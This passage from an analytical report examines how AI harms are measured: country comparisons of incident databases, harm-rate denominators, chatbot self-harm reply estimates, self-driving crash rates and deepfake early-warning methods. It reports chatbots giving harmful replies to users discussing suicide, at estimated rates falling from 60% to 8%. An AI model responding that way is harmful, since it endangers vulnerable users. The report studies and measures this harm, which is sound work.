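Country comparisons are even less reliable for incidents, because the counts depend on each country's press. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that AIM, AIAAIC and AIID rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. The paper does not sort its 1,331 incidents by country, and it warns that places with little coverage are probably under-represented.

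In this invented example, two countries suffer the same amount of harm:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events that local news outlets report | 200 | 50 |
| Reported events that reach the database | 100 | 5 |

If two countries experience the same harm but Country A has more reporters, four times as many of its incidents might make the news. If Country A also publishes in English, the database might pick up half of its reported events but only a tenth of Country B's. Country A's count would then be 20 times as high as Country B's. One person's interest can also reverse such a gap, as when Kosovo accounted for at least a tenth of AIID's new records over three months.

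Differences in press freedom make country rankings misleading for some harms. If police wrongly arrest people because of facial recognition, journalists in a free country can interview the victims and read the court files. Where reporters risk prison for doing this, the database may show no wrongful arrests at all. The same newspapers might still cover voice-cloning scams, because those stories don't embarrass the government. The country would then appear to have a problem with fraud but not with police misconduct.

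Another reason American counts are probably too high relative to other countries' is that AIM's language model could easily record where a company is based instead of where the harm happened. Many of the best-known AI companies are based in the US and are often sued there. A news story about a chatbot that misled people in several countries may name only the company and an American court, and the model fills in the country from a few such articles.

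An incident can also involve three countries. Suppose a fraudster in Spain uses an American company's tool to clone a voice and steal from a pensioner in Japan. A good record would include all three:

| Country of the | In this case | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | United States | A regulator that can make the company change the tool |
| User | Spain | The police looking for the fraudster |
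| Victim | Japan | A government that wants to know how much harm its residents suffer |

The victim's country is the best choice for a national total of harm. It matches what most people would understand by "AI incidents in Japan", and it doesn't change if the company moves its headquarters. The other two countries can publish their own tables, but adding all three together would count one theft three times.

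If the fraudster also steals from people in South Korea, the incident belongs in both countries' totals but only once in the world total. Counting the people harmed avoids this problem, since each victim can be assigned to one country. If nobody knows where the victims live, the record should give the country as "unknown". Using the developer's country instead would assign many of the least documented cases to the US.

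Researchers could test directly how large the language bias is. Those who speak Portuguese, for example, could search a month of Brazilian news for AI incidents and check how many are in AIM. If AIM had 15 out of 100, and a similar search of British news found 60 out of 100, AIM would understate the ratio of Brazilian to British reported incidents by a factor of about four. The test would miss events that the press did not cover, so even a corrected count would not support a ranking of countries by harm.

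### Getting surveys to match

Bick and colleagues' worker surveys show that one question can work in seven countries. Statistics offices could do the same for firms by adding an identical question to the surveys they already run. It should cover any business purpose, list the technologies and specify the period. Eurostat already gives national offices a model questionnaire that specifies who should answer, and the shared question should come with the same instruction. Each office could keep its own questions for its long-term series.

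A fixed list of technologies will go out of date, but firms tick each technology separately, so Eurostat can measure the effect of adding one. In 2025 it added AI that generates images, video or sound, and it can count the firms that ticked only that technology. Publishing the total with and without these firms would show roughly how much of the year's growth came from the longer list.

The OECD is well placed to get countries to agree on the wording of AI questions. It has long published model surveys on how businesses and households use information technology. Countries can adopt modules of these surveys separately, and a short set of AI questions would fit this format. Countries could agree most easily before they start new series. Statistics Canada, for example, plans to publish the first business figures from its new technology programme, TechStat, in 2027.

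Comparable figures require good samples as well as a shared question. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) found that 61% of the small and medium-sized firms it surveyed used AI, based on 2,018 responses from 12 countries, as reported in Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs*. That is an average of 168 responses per country, which gives each national figure a margin of error of about seven percentage points from chance alone. A survey of this size can identify common obstacles, but it can't reliably rank countries with similar results. It would be much better to include the shared question in the big national surveys.

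Until countries share a question, they can ask two questions side by side. Bick and colleagues did this to test a smaller change. They asked one random group of Americans whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it, and asked another group about use straight away. Fewer people in the first group reported using it, perhaps because some guessed that saying they had never heard of it would shorten the survey. The team repeated the experiment in early 2026 and used the results to adjust its 2025 figures, because everyone surveyed in 2025 had first been asked whether they had heard of generative AI. The adjustment assumes that the effect was the same in both years.

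The Census Bureau could likewise give a random half of its sample Eurostat's list. It could then use the ratio between the two halves' results to convert its regular figures into ones comparable with Eurostat's. The Bureau would need to repeat the test every year or two, because the ratio should shrink as managers get better at recognising AI without a list.

Each country should measure its own factor. The prediction of 34% in effect used a bridging factor borrowed from Europe, and it was twice what American firms reported when the Bureau asked them. A European statistical office could also ask half of its sample the American question. If the factor were similar in Europe and the United States, other countries could borrow it with more confidence.

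Countries that ask identical survey questions will still get different average adoption rates if their mix of industries differs. Across the OECD, 57.3% of information and communication firms use AI, compared with 19.1% of manufacturers, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In a country with only these two industries and these adoption rates, the national rate would be about 27% if information and communication firms made up 20% of businesses, but about 21% if they made up 5%. The country at 21% would not need a campaign to help its manufacturers catch up with those in the country at 27%, because manufacturers in both countries use AI at the same rate.

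Bick and colleagues attribute 55% of the average gap in AI use between American and European workers to differences in the make-up of the workforce, mainly occupation, industry and firm size. Adjusting for industry alone would not be enough. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) uses firm-level data from 15 OECD countries and finds that large firms' greater use of technology is not due to the industries they are in. Offices should therefore publish the raw share alongside one that gives every country the same mix of industries and firm sizes.

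That adjustment requires common industry codes, and the American and European systems don't match exactly. Europe puts wholesale and retail trade in one category, while the US has two, which is easy to fix by combining the American figures. Waste management is harder because Europe groups it with water supply, while the US groups it with administrative services. A comparison of "administrative services" would therefore include rubbish collectors only in the American figures. Removing them would require recoding individual firms, which the Census Bureau can do but outside researchers can't, because only the Bureau holds the detailed records.

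## Turning incident counts into rates

Hardly any official body publishes data on both harm and exposure, so researchers have estimated harm rates by combining figures from company statements, surveys and crash reports. Their estimates suggest that harm per use has fallen for both chatbots and self-driving cars. However, some of the data is limited, and dividing by a different measure of exposure can show the rate rising instead of falling.

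### Choosing a denominator

A denominator is suitable for measuring the rate of a harm if each extra unit is one more chance for the harm to happen. The share of firms that use AI is unsuitable because it doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI.

In this invented example, AI wrongly refuses three times as many loans in the second year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 3,000 |
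| Share of lenders that use AI | 40% | 50% |
| Applications that AI decides | 1 million | 5 million |
| Refusals per percentage point of lenders | 25 | 60 |
| Refusals per 1,000 applications | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Dividing the incident count by the share of lenders makes AI look more than twice as dangerous as before, while dividing it by the number of applications makes AI look 40% safer. Applications are the right denominator here because a lender can only refuse someone who applies.

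Police use of facial recognition is a real example of the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of American jurisdictions whose police use it rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, police searches on one commercial service doubled. A rate of wrongful arrests per police force using the technology would not account for nearly all of that growth in searches.

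Counting users instead of firms helps only a little. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Insurers have a similar problem when they set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise them to consider how much AI a customer uses as well as its revenue or headcount, because use tends to jump when a company moves from a trial to full production.

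A denominator can also be too broad. If millions of people start asking chatbots for recipes, self-harm cases per conversation will fall, although suicidal users are no safer. Dividing by the amount of text processed can also mislead, because models that "reason" before they answer process far more text per question than older ones. Harm per unit of text would drop after a switch to such models even if the answers were just as bad.

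The same incident count may need different denominators for different purposes. A regulator needs harm per relevant conversation to tell whether a chatbot has improved, while a health ministry needs harm per 100,000 residents to tell how much its population suffers.

### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues have turned these choices into a procedure. The analyst begins by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts, on the model of the questions that doctors use to search for medical evidence. These are two of the team's own:

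| | Chatbots and self-harm | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots | Autonomous vehicles |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Each million miles on US public roads |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it | An incident with injury or property damage |
| Timeframe | Calendar year | Calendar year |

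Writing the question down stops an analyst from changing it later without saying so. It can also show that the question is too narrow. A search for suicides among teenagers might find few exact matches but many similar cases, such as adult suicides or nonfatal attempts, and the analyst could then widen the question.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. The procedure sorts evidence into four tiers:

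| Tier | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstain |

Analysts give no estimate if the experts can't agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The final result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases provide only a minimum for harm, and they work well for this once someone has removed duplicates, which are common in AIM.

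Last, the analyst combines the two trends:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: carry on |

Under the written definitions, a steady harm rate with rising exposure counts as mitigating, but the team's software labels a result "unclassifiable" if any trend is within about 5% of zero. A government with perfect data showing a steady harm rate would therefore get the same label as one with no data. Adding a separate "stable" label would fix this.

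### From weekly users to harmful replies

The chatbot question shows how much work a Tier 2 estimate can take. No company publishes the number of Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide, so the team began with ChatGPT's weekly users and worked towards it:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Americans who use any chatbot in a week | 34 million | 243 million |
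| Those who show signs of suicidal planning or intent | 51,000 | 365,000 |

To get from the first row to the second, the team assumed that 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up for rival chatbots. For the third row, the team took 0.15% of users, a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Counting one conversation a week for each of these users gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

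The team then estimated, from results OpenAI had published for successive models, that ChatGPT replied badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table below splits up 2025, assuming that the number of conversations grew linearly. Its totals are close to the team's rounded figures of 12 million conversations and 4 million harmful replies.

| | Relevant conversations | Share with a harmful reply | Harmful replies |
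|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.3 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.1 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 11.6 million | 34% | 3.9 million |

With the team's rounded figures, harm per conversation fell from 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 to 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33. The change in the rate is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure:

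**(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56**

The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, which would equal about 1.8 and mean that chatbots had become more dangerous. The printed answer, 0.55, is correct apart from rounding. Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

On these assumptions, harmful replies peaked at about 600,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 120,000 by December, roughly the same as in January 2024, when there were only a seventh as many relevant conversations. A government that looked only at the annual totals would have concluded that harm was still growing when it had already fallen by four fifths from its peak. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and a reversal within one period, but quarterly figures would have shown this one.

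### What the calculation takes on trust

The number of users and the 0.15% have little effect on the harm rate. If twice as many people discuss suicide with chatbots as OpenAI estimates, the conversations and the harmful replies both double, and the rate stays the same. The rate is an average of the 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period, so it depends almost entirely on those three percentages.

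The error rates come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. The company warns that the rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high.

The fall in the rate could still be real, since an exaggeration by the same proportion in both years would cancel out. There is some evidence that this happened in the last step, from the August version of GPT-5 to the October one. Bad replies fell from 23% to 9% in OpenAI's automated tests, a drop of about 61%, and the company estimates that they fell by 65% in real conversations.

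The larger step, from the older GPT-4o to the October version, is less certain. Going from 60% to 8% is a drop of 87%, but clinicians who compared the two models' replies found only 52% fewer undesired answers. Applying the clinicians' figure to the 60% gives 29% for the last three months of 2025. The rate for the whole year would then be between 43% and 49%, depending on what happened in August and September. That would still be an improvement on 2024, but a much smaller one. OpenAI published no comparable results for models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

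The team's boldest assumption was that every other chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Over time, this assumption had to cover twice as much of the market, because ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. As of May 2026, Google had not said how many people discuss suicide with Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

In Anthropic's published tests, its Claude models responded appropriately 97% to 99% of the time when given a single message that involved a clear risk. When they had to take over a real conversation that an older model had sometimes handled badly, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 91%. These results can't be used in the calculation because Anthropic's tests differ from OpenAI's. They suggest that rivals were improving too, but also that the share of bad replies depends heavily on how a company measures it.

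The overall rate would probably have fallen even if the rivals, which had a little over a third of the conversations in 2025, hadn't improved. If they had given harmful replies 60% of the time all year while ChatGPT improved as estimated, the combined rate would have been about 43%. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its size.

Teenagers may be an exception. Most of the best-known suicides blamed on chatbots involve them, and many teenagers use companion apps designed to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest such app, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's percentages are a poor guide to companion apps, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking a separate question about them.

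### How sure is "mitigating"?

The team gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. The factor for harm was 2, meaning a 95% chance that the true figure lies between half and double the estimate, and the factor for exposure was 1.5. A computer then drew thousands of random values from those ranges and classified 58.6% of the draws as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

On the team's own inputs, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation is higher than 58.6%. In a recalculation from the published formula, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the remaining 68% or so among the trajectories, and labels everything else "unclassifiable". This rule is deliberately cautious, but a minister who saw "58.6%" would need someone to explain that it is not the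 probability that the harm rate fell.

The draws also treat the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the team calculated both from the same number of conversations. An error in that number would leave the harm rate unchanged, so drawing the two separately overstates the uncertainty. But the uncertainty factors are rough guesses, and none of these percentages is precise enough to report with decimal places.

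### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are a better test of the method because American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Reports for cars with automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles to about 5.5. With smaller uncertainty factors for harm, the weight on "mitigating" was 91%.

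The weak point is the mileage for 2025. The team divided the total distance that Waymo, the largest operator, had ever driven by Waymo's share of the industry. It used the average of two figures for that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The 68% is a strange choice, since Waymo's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. But the rate is lower than the year before with either figure, at about 4.4 reports per million miles using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone.

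Duplicate reports of the same crash affect the trend only if they became more or less common. A new version of the regulator's reporting order dates from June 2025, so there could also be a series break in the middle of the second year.

California's data show a similar but weaker pattern. Abraham and colleagues compared the number of incidents with the miles companies reported to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was flat. Incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years, but the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time.

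The mileage figures are also incomplete. Companies must file the yearly reports for cars with testing permits but not for those with deployment permits, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Robotaxi miles therefore drop out of the denominator when the cars move from testing to regular service. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) puts test mileage at 4.5 million in the last year of the study, down from over 9 million the year before. Waymo reported only 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. Yet its total for all its driverless driving rose from 100 million miles in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026.

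Missing miles make the later rates look too high, so the true rate per mile may have fallen faster than the study found. The incident counts also don't match the mileage, because they appear to come from AIID, which covers the whole world and whose monthly totals barely track California's collisions. Dividing worldwide news stories by Californian test miles doesn't give a meaningful crash rate, whatever the p-value. The DMV has proposed rules requiring companies to report deployment mileage too. With those figures and the state's compulsory collision reports, anyone could calculate the rate properly.

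### All incidents against all use

In a much more ambitious attempt, Trout and colleagues calculated a single ratio of incidents to usage for all "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models and the products built on them. They averaged four measures of incidents: relevant AIID entries, lawsuits, and two sets of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their products. For usage, they averaged the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which they counted twice.

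| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.8 |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.3 |
| Incidents ÷ usage | 1 | 0.2 |

Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% in two years. To test this result, the team recalculated the ratio without each measure in turn and then without each pair, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose only when they left out both AIID and the lawsuits, partly because the remaining measures lack data for 2023.

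This is good evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that AI became safer, because the reporting probability may have fallen instead of the harm rate. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as individual failures become too ordinary to attract coverage. An 80% drop in the share of incidents recorded would produce the same ratio, even if the harm rate had not changed.

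The improvement is far smaller in like-for-like figures. From 2024 to 2025, the measure of OpenAI's action against harmful content grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The ratio between them therefore fell by about 12%, whereas the overall ratio fell by an average of more than 50% a year. OpenAI may also have become better at finding harmful content, which would hide some of the progress.

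The team acknowledges other problems. Three yearly figures can't establish a statistical trend. The incident index combines actual harm, misuse that a company prevented, and unproven claims in court. Businesses rarely disclose their own failures, and most of the usage measures concern consumers. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable, although it also argues in the paper that the worst losses are getting bigger. As a measure of safety, the ratio is too broad to guide any particular policy. For example, it gives a regulator of companion apps no information about those apps.

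### Where attackers set the exposure

Harm rates work best when harm is a side effect of ordinary use. They work less well for crime, because criminals choose their targets, hide what they do and don't report their failures, so nobody knows how many attacks there were.

Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after cyberattacks that use AI. Their main source of data on harm, a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon, recorded 117 breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees in the year to October 2024, and 50 in the following year. But breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in about 70% of cases, so the team couldn't tell whether harm had gone up or down.

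The denominator, the number of attempted attacks, was even worse. Verizon's data come from outside investigators, and large firms probably call them in mainly when something has been stolen and deal with most failed attacks themselves. Dividing breaches by all the attacks in the data would give attackers a success rate of 87% in the first year and 96% in the second. Those rates are too high, so the team did not calculate one.

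For investment scams that use deepfakes, the choice of denominator decides the answer. Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, has been stable, while the number of attempted scams is unknown. The last two rows of this table are therefore guesses:

| Denominator | Change in denominator | Change in complaints per unit |
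|---|---|---|
| Adults who use the internet | None | Up 52% |
| Attempted scams, if they doubled | Up 100% | Down 24% |
| Attempted scams, if they quadrupled | Up 300% | Down 62% |

The team called this case unclassifiable too, although it thought that attempts had probably grown faster than losses.

Even a perfect count of attempts could mislead a government, because AI makes fraud easier to attempt. If fraudsters send ten times as many messages and each is a quarter as likely to succeed, the number of victims rises by 150%, yet the trajectory is "mitigating" because victims per message fall by 75%. Mengesha and colleagues consider the general population a weak denominator for fraud because it doesn't show who was targeted. That is a good reason not to use it to measure whether people are getting better at spotting scams. But victims per 100,000 residents is the better measure for a government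 that wants to know how much its residents are losing, and a victim survey could supply it.

### When a falling rate hides a growing problem

Total harm shrinks only if the harm rate falls faster than exposure grows. Conversations about suicide tripled, so the share of harmful replies would have had to fall from 60% to below 20% to reduce the yearly total. It fell only to 33%, so the total rose. Two harms can both be labelled "mitigating" even if one of them hurts more people every year, which is why Mengesha and colleagues say the label should always appear next to the underlying estimates.

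An average rate can even fall when no product has become safer. In this invented example, people hold most of their new conversations with the less dangerous of two chatbots:

| | Conversations, first year | Harmful | Conversations, second year | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1 million | 10% | 9 million | 10% |
| Companion app | 1 million | 50% | 1 million | 60% |
| Both | 2 million | 30% | 10 million | 15% |

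The combined rate halves, even though the general chatbot's rate stays the same and the companion app's rate rises. Separate rates for each product would show this, as would separate rates for adults and children.

Each incident may also do more damage than before. Trout and colleagues contrast a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with the wrongful-death lawsuits families have since brought against AI companies. Even if incidents per use fell by 80%, a tenfold increase in the average loss would double the loss per use, and an insurer would raise its prices.

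AI incidents can also increase while total harm falls. Crashes of self-driving cars nearly doubled in the federal reports, but humans would otherwise have driven some of those journeys, and some of those drivers would have crashed. If human drivers would have caused more injuries per million miles than the self-driving cars did, the growth in AI crashes came with fewer injuries overall. To find out, a government needs the crash rate for human drivers on the same roads, with the same threshold for what counts as a crash.

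## Testing whether the figures give early warning

A government can use incident figures as an early warning only if the warning comes while the harm is still small, is right often enough that officials keep taking it seriously, and reaches someone who can act. The harm rates for chatbots and self-driving cars come too late because they compare one finished year with another.

Abraham and colleagues have made the most developed attempt at a warning system for AI incidents, which they adapted from disease surveillance. So far it has been more useful for describing past incidents than for warning of new ones.

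### Six phases of a harm

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies couldn't count cases accurately but still had to make decisions, so they classified the outbreak by phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and rare relative to use |
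| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, with no effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have levelled off at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them rarer and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are rare and mild because controls work |

A harm's phase should help a government decide how much effort to put into responding. A harm in either of the first two phases may need only monitoring, while one that is expanding rapidly needs immediate investigation. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if fraudsters learn to beat a safeguard that used to stop them.

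Before assigning a phase, the team adds to the incident count an estimate of recent incidents that nobody has reported yet. It also adjusts the count for exposure, measured by miles driven in the case of self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it also adjusts for media attention, measured by Google searches for the word. The team then uses a set of rules to assign the phase from the level of the corrected figure and its direction over three months.

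The correction for late reports is largest in the most recent month, the one that matters most for a warning. For deepfakes, the team let the correction multiply the latest count by up to five. At that limit, one recorded incident would become five and two would become ten, so a chance difference of one incident would look like a difference of five.

Self-driving cars show how easily the rules can raise an alarm. The rules classified the cars as being in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, the last month of data, when the corrected count was four incidents. But the team forecast that the count would immediately return to its usual level of about 0.8 a month. The team also attributed the rise to more cars on the road, although its definition of rapid expansion requires incidents to grow faster than use.

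### The deepfake break

Abraham and colleagues' most interesting result concerns deepfakes. They took 296 deepfake incidents from AIID, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and estimated how many incidents to expect each month given the available tools, public interest and the trend over time. They then compared this with the number recorded:

**excess risk = ln(incidents recorded) − ln(incidents expected)**

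If the model's expected count is four incidents and AIID records eight, the excess is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both counts are four, the excess is zero. An algorithm then divided the months into periods with different average levels of excess risk.

The algorithm found a lasting rise that began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. AIID recorded an average of 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before then and 6.5 a month afterwards. Excess risk stayed high on average for the remaining 43 months.

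With a year's notice, banks could have stopped relying on voices to identify customers, and legislators could have dealt with fake sexual images before the tools for making them became common. But probably no one could have seen the break at the time.

### Visible at the time or only in hindsight

The algorithm finds a break by comparing the months before and after it, but in March 2022 the data for later months did not yet exist. The expected number of incidents also depends on a trend that the team estimated from the whole period, including the 2023 surge. An analyst in 2022 would have estimated a different trend and therefore different excess risks.

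There were also very few incidents. AIID averaged 0.7 a month from October 2021 to December 2022, up from about 0.3. If an analyst had raised an alarm when the raw count reached at least three in three months, the alarm would have gone off by chance about 6% of the time at the old rate, and only 35% of the time at the new rate. After a full year, when the surge had already begun, an alarm set at eight or more incidents would have detected the change only about 60% of the time.

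The date of the break also depends on the settings:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the higher-risk period |
|---|---|
| Main result | March 2022 |
| Older tools lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months instead of 24 | February 2022 |
| Older tools lose half their weight in 24 months, in a separate check | September 2021 |
| Five periods instead of three | January 2023 |

The third version is odd because its settings appear to match those of the main result. The fourth matters most for early warning. If the higher-risk period began in January 2023, the corrections gave no advance notice, because the raw count also surged that year.

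The proposed cause doesn't fit a break in March 2022 well either. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of easy face-swapping tools such as Roop, but they write in their appendix that Roop set off the "2023 viral explosion".

All versions show that deepfake incidents rose sometime between late 2021 and early 2023 and stayed at the higher level. This is good evidence of a lasting change in what AIID recorded, though growing press interest in AI may explain some of it.

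A much simpler method might have detected the surge as early as the five-period version dates it. If an analyst in 2022 had set an alarm at four deepfake incidents a month, it would have gone off falsely in fewer than one month in 100. At the average rate for 2023 and 2024, it would have had a 90% chance of going off in the first month.

To test a warning system fairly, researchers would go through past months in order, giving it only the reports that existed at the time. They would record when it first gave a correct warning and how many false alarms it had raised before then. Abraham and colleagues instead analysed the whole period at once. McGregor, a member of the team, told the US government workshop that estimating the current state of AI incidents is possible but "super hard".

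### Stars as a measure of exposure

Abraham and colleagues measured exposure to deepfakes using GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark projects by giving them stars. They added up the stars of eight popular tools for faking faces and voices, and halved each star's weight every 24 months.

GitHub stars are a weak measure of how many deepfakes people make. A star doesn't show that someone has used a tool, and a fraudster can use one every day without adding to the count. The count also leaves out commercial apps, which are easier for most people to use than code from GitHub.

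The choice of tools also relies on hindsight. The team picked the top eight as of December 2025, and an analyst in early 2022 could not have known which tools would be on that list.

The denominator can hide a growing problem. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, about twice the average of the previous two years. But the number of stars had grown so much that the corrected risk was back near its historical average. In the version with five periods, the six-phase rules therefore label these months "rare, mitigated". A minister who saw only the label might have moved staff to other work just as deepfake incidents reached a record high. Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the risk had really returned to normal or the denominator had simply grown faster than the incidents.

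The correction for media attention has a similar weakness. If a real wave of deepfakes makes more people search for "deepfake", part of the wave will be wrongly attributed to publicity. In the team's model, a large rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), so the right size for the correction is very uncertain.

Forecasts were no more useful. Three models predicted averages of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the following year. The lowest forecast implies that the problem had largely gone away, and the highest implies that it would keep growing.

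### Why experts should declare the phase

Abraham and colleagues conclude that their model can't determine a phase by itself, partly because AIID's monthly totals barely track California's record of collisions. They want a panel of experts to declare the phase, using the model's results as one piece of evidence, much as health officials declare an epidemic.

To show how this could work, they read AIID's reports on self-driving cars without using company mileage or safety reports. They identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. A reader who knows the industry can recognise such events from a single article, whereas an algorithm detects only that the count rose by one.

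But this is a demonstration rather than a test, because the team already knew the outcome. The three events also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. A real test would require a panel to declare phases every quarter and publish its reasons, so that others could later check how often it was right. Experts can also share blind spots or have ties to the industry they are judging.

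Official declarations would at least replace informal ones. In early 2026, a post on AIID's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described the post as a study that had found fraud "on an industrial scale". The public evidently wants someone to say how serious the problem is, and it would be better if a body with a published method did so.

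A correct declaration still achieves little if nobody can act on it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests within days. Regulators knew which companies ran such cars and could withdraw their permits. By contrast, thousands of people had copied the code for deepfake tools before any government responded, and nobody can recall those copies. Abraham and colleagues suggest acting instead through the companies that supply computing power, run AI models or host deepfake videos.

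Their evidence that this works is thin. They compare the three months before and after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and report that deepfake risk fell sharply. At the time, AIID recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each three-month window would have contained fewer than one incident on average. These figures can't establish that platforms can do more than international declarations, though that is a reasonable view.

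### The arithmetic of alarms

A statistics office could use a simple rule instead, such as raising an alarm whenever the monthly count reaches a set number. How well this works depends mostly on how many incidents there are. If incidents happen independently at a steady average of *m* a month, the chance of exactly *k* in a given month is:

**e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!**

Suppose a type of harm normally averages four incidents a month, and the office raises an alarm at eight or more. The chance of seven or fewer incidents in a normal month is 94.9%, so about 5% of normal months will produce a false alarm. If the true average doubles to eight, the alarm will go off in the first month about 55% of the time, and at least once in the first three months 91% of the time.

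One false alarm every 20 months is tolerable, but a government would want to watch many kinds of harm. If each of the OECD's 14 themes had an average of four incidents a month and the same alarm, at least one would raise a false alarm in 52% of months. The office could set the threshold higher, but it would then miss more real changes:

| Alarm when a month reaches | False alarm in one category | At least one false alarm among 14 | Doubling caught in its first month |
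|---|---|---|---|
| 8 incidents | 5% | 52% | 55% |
| 9 incidents | 2% | 26% | 41% |
| 10 incidents | 0.8% | 11% | 28% |
| 11 incidents | 0.3% | 4% | 18% |

With a threshold of eight, officials would get eight or nine false alarms a year. If one category really doubled during the year, they would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing in the first month, but the real alarm would look the same as the false ones.

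Real incidents also cluster. One famous case can inspire imitators and send journalists looking for similar stories. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance in the number of deepfake incidents was 1.85 times what a steady rate would produce. With that much variation, the false alarm rate at eight incidents rises from 5% to about 11%, and at least one of 14 categories would raise a false alarm in roughly four months out of five. The duplicates in AIM would make this worse.

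Late reporting makes it harder to detect a real increase. If only half of each month's incidents appear in time, the office will see about two in a normal month and about four after a doubling. It could keep the false alarm rate at about 5% by lowering the threshold to five incidents, but it would then catch only 37% of doublings in the first month, down from 55%.

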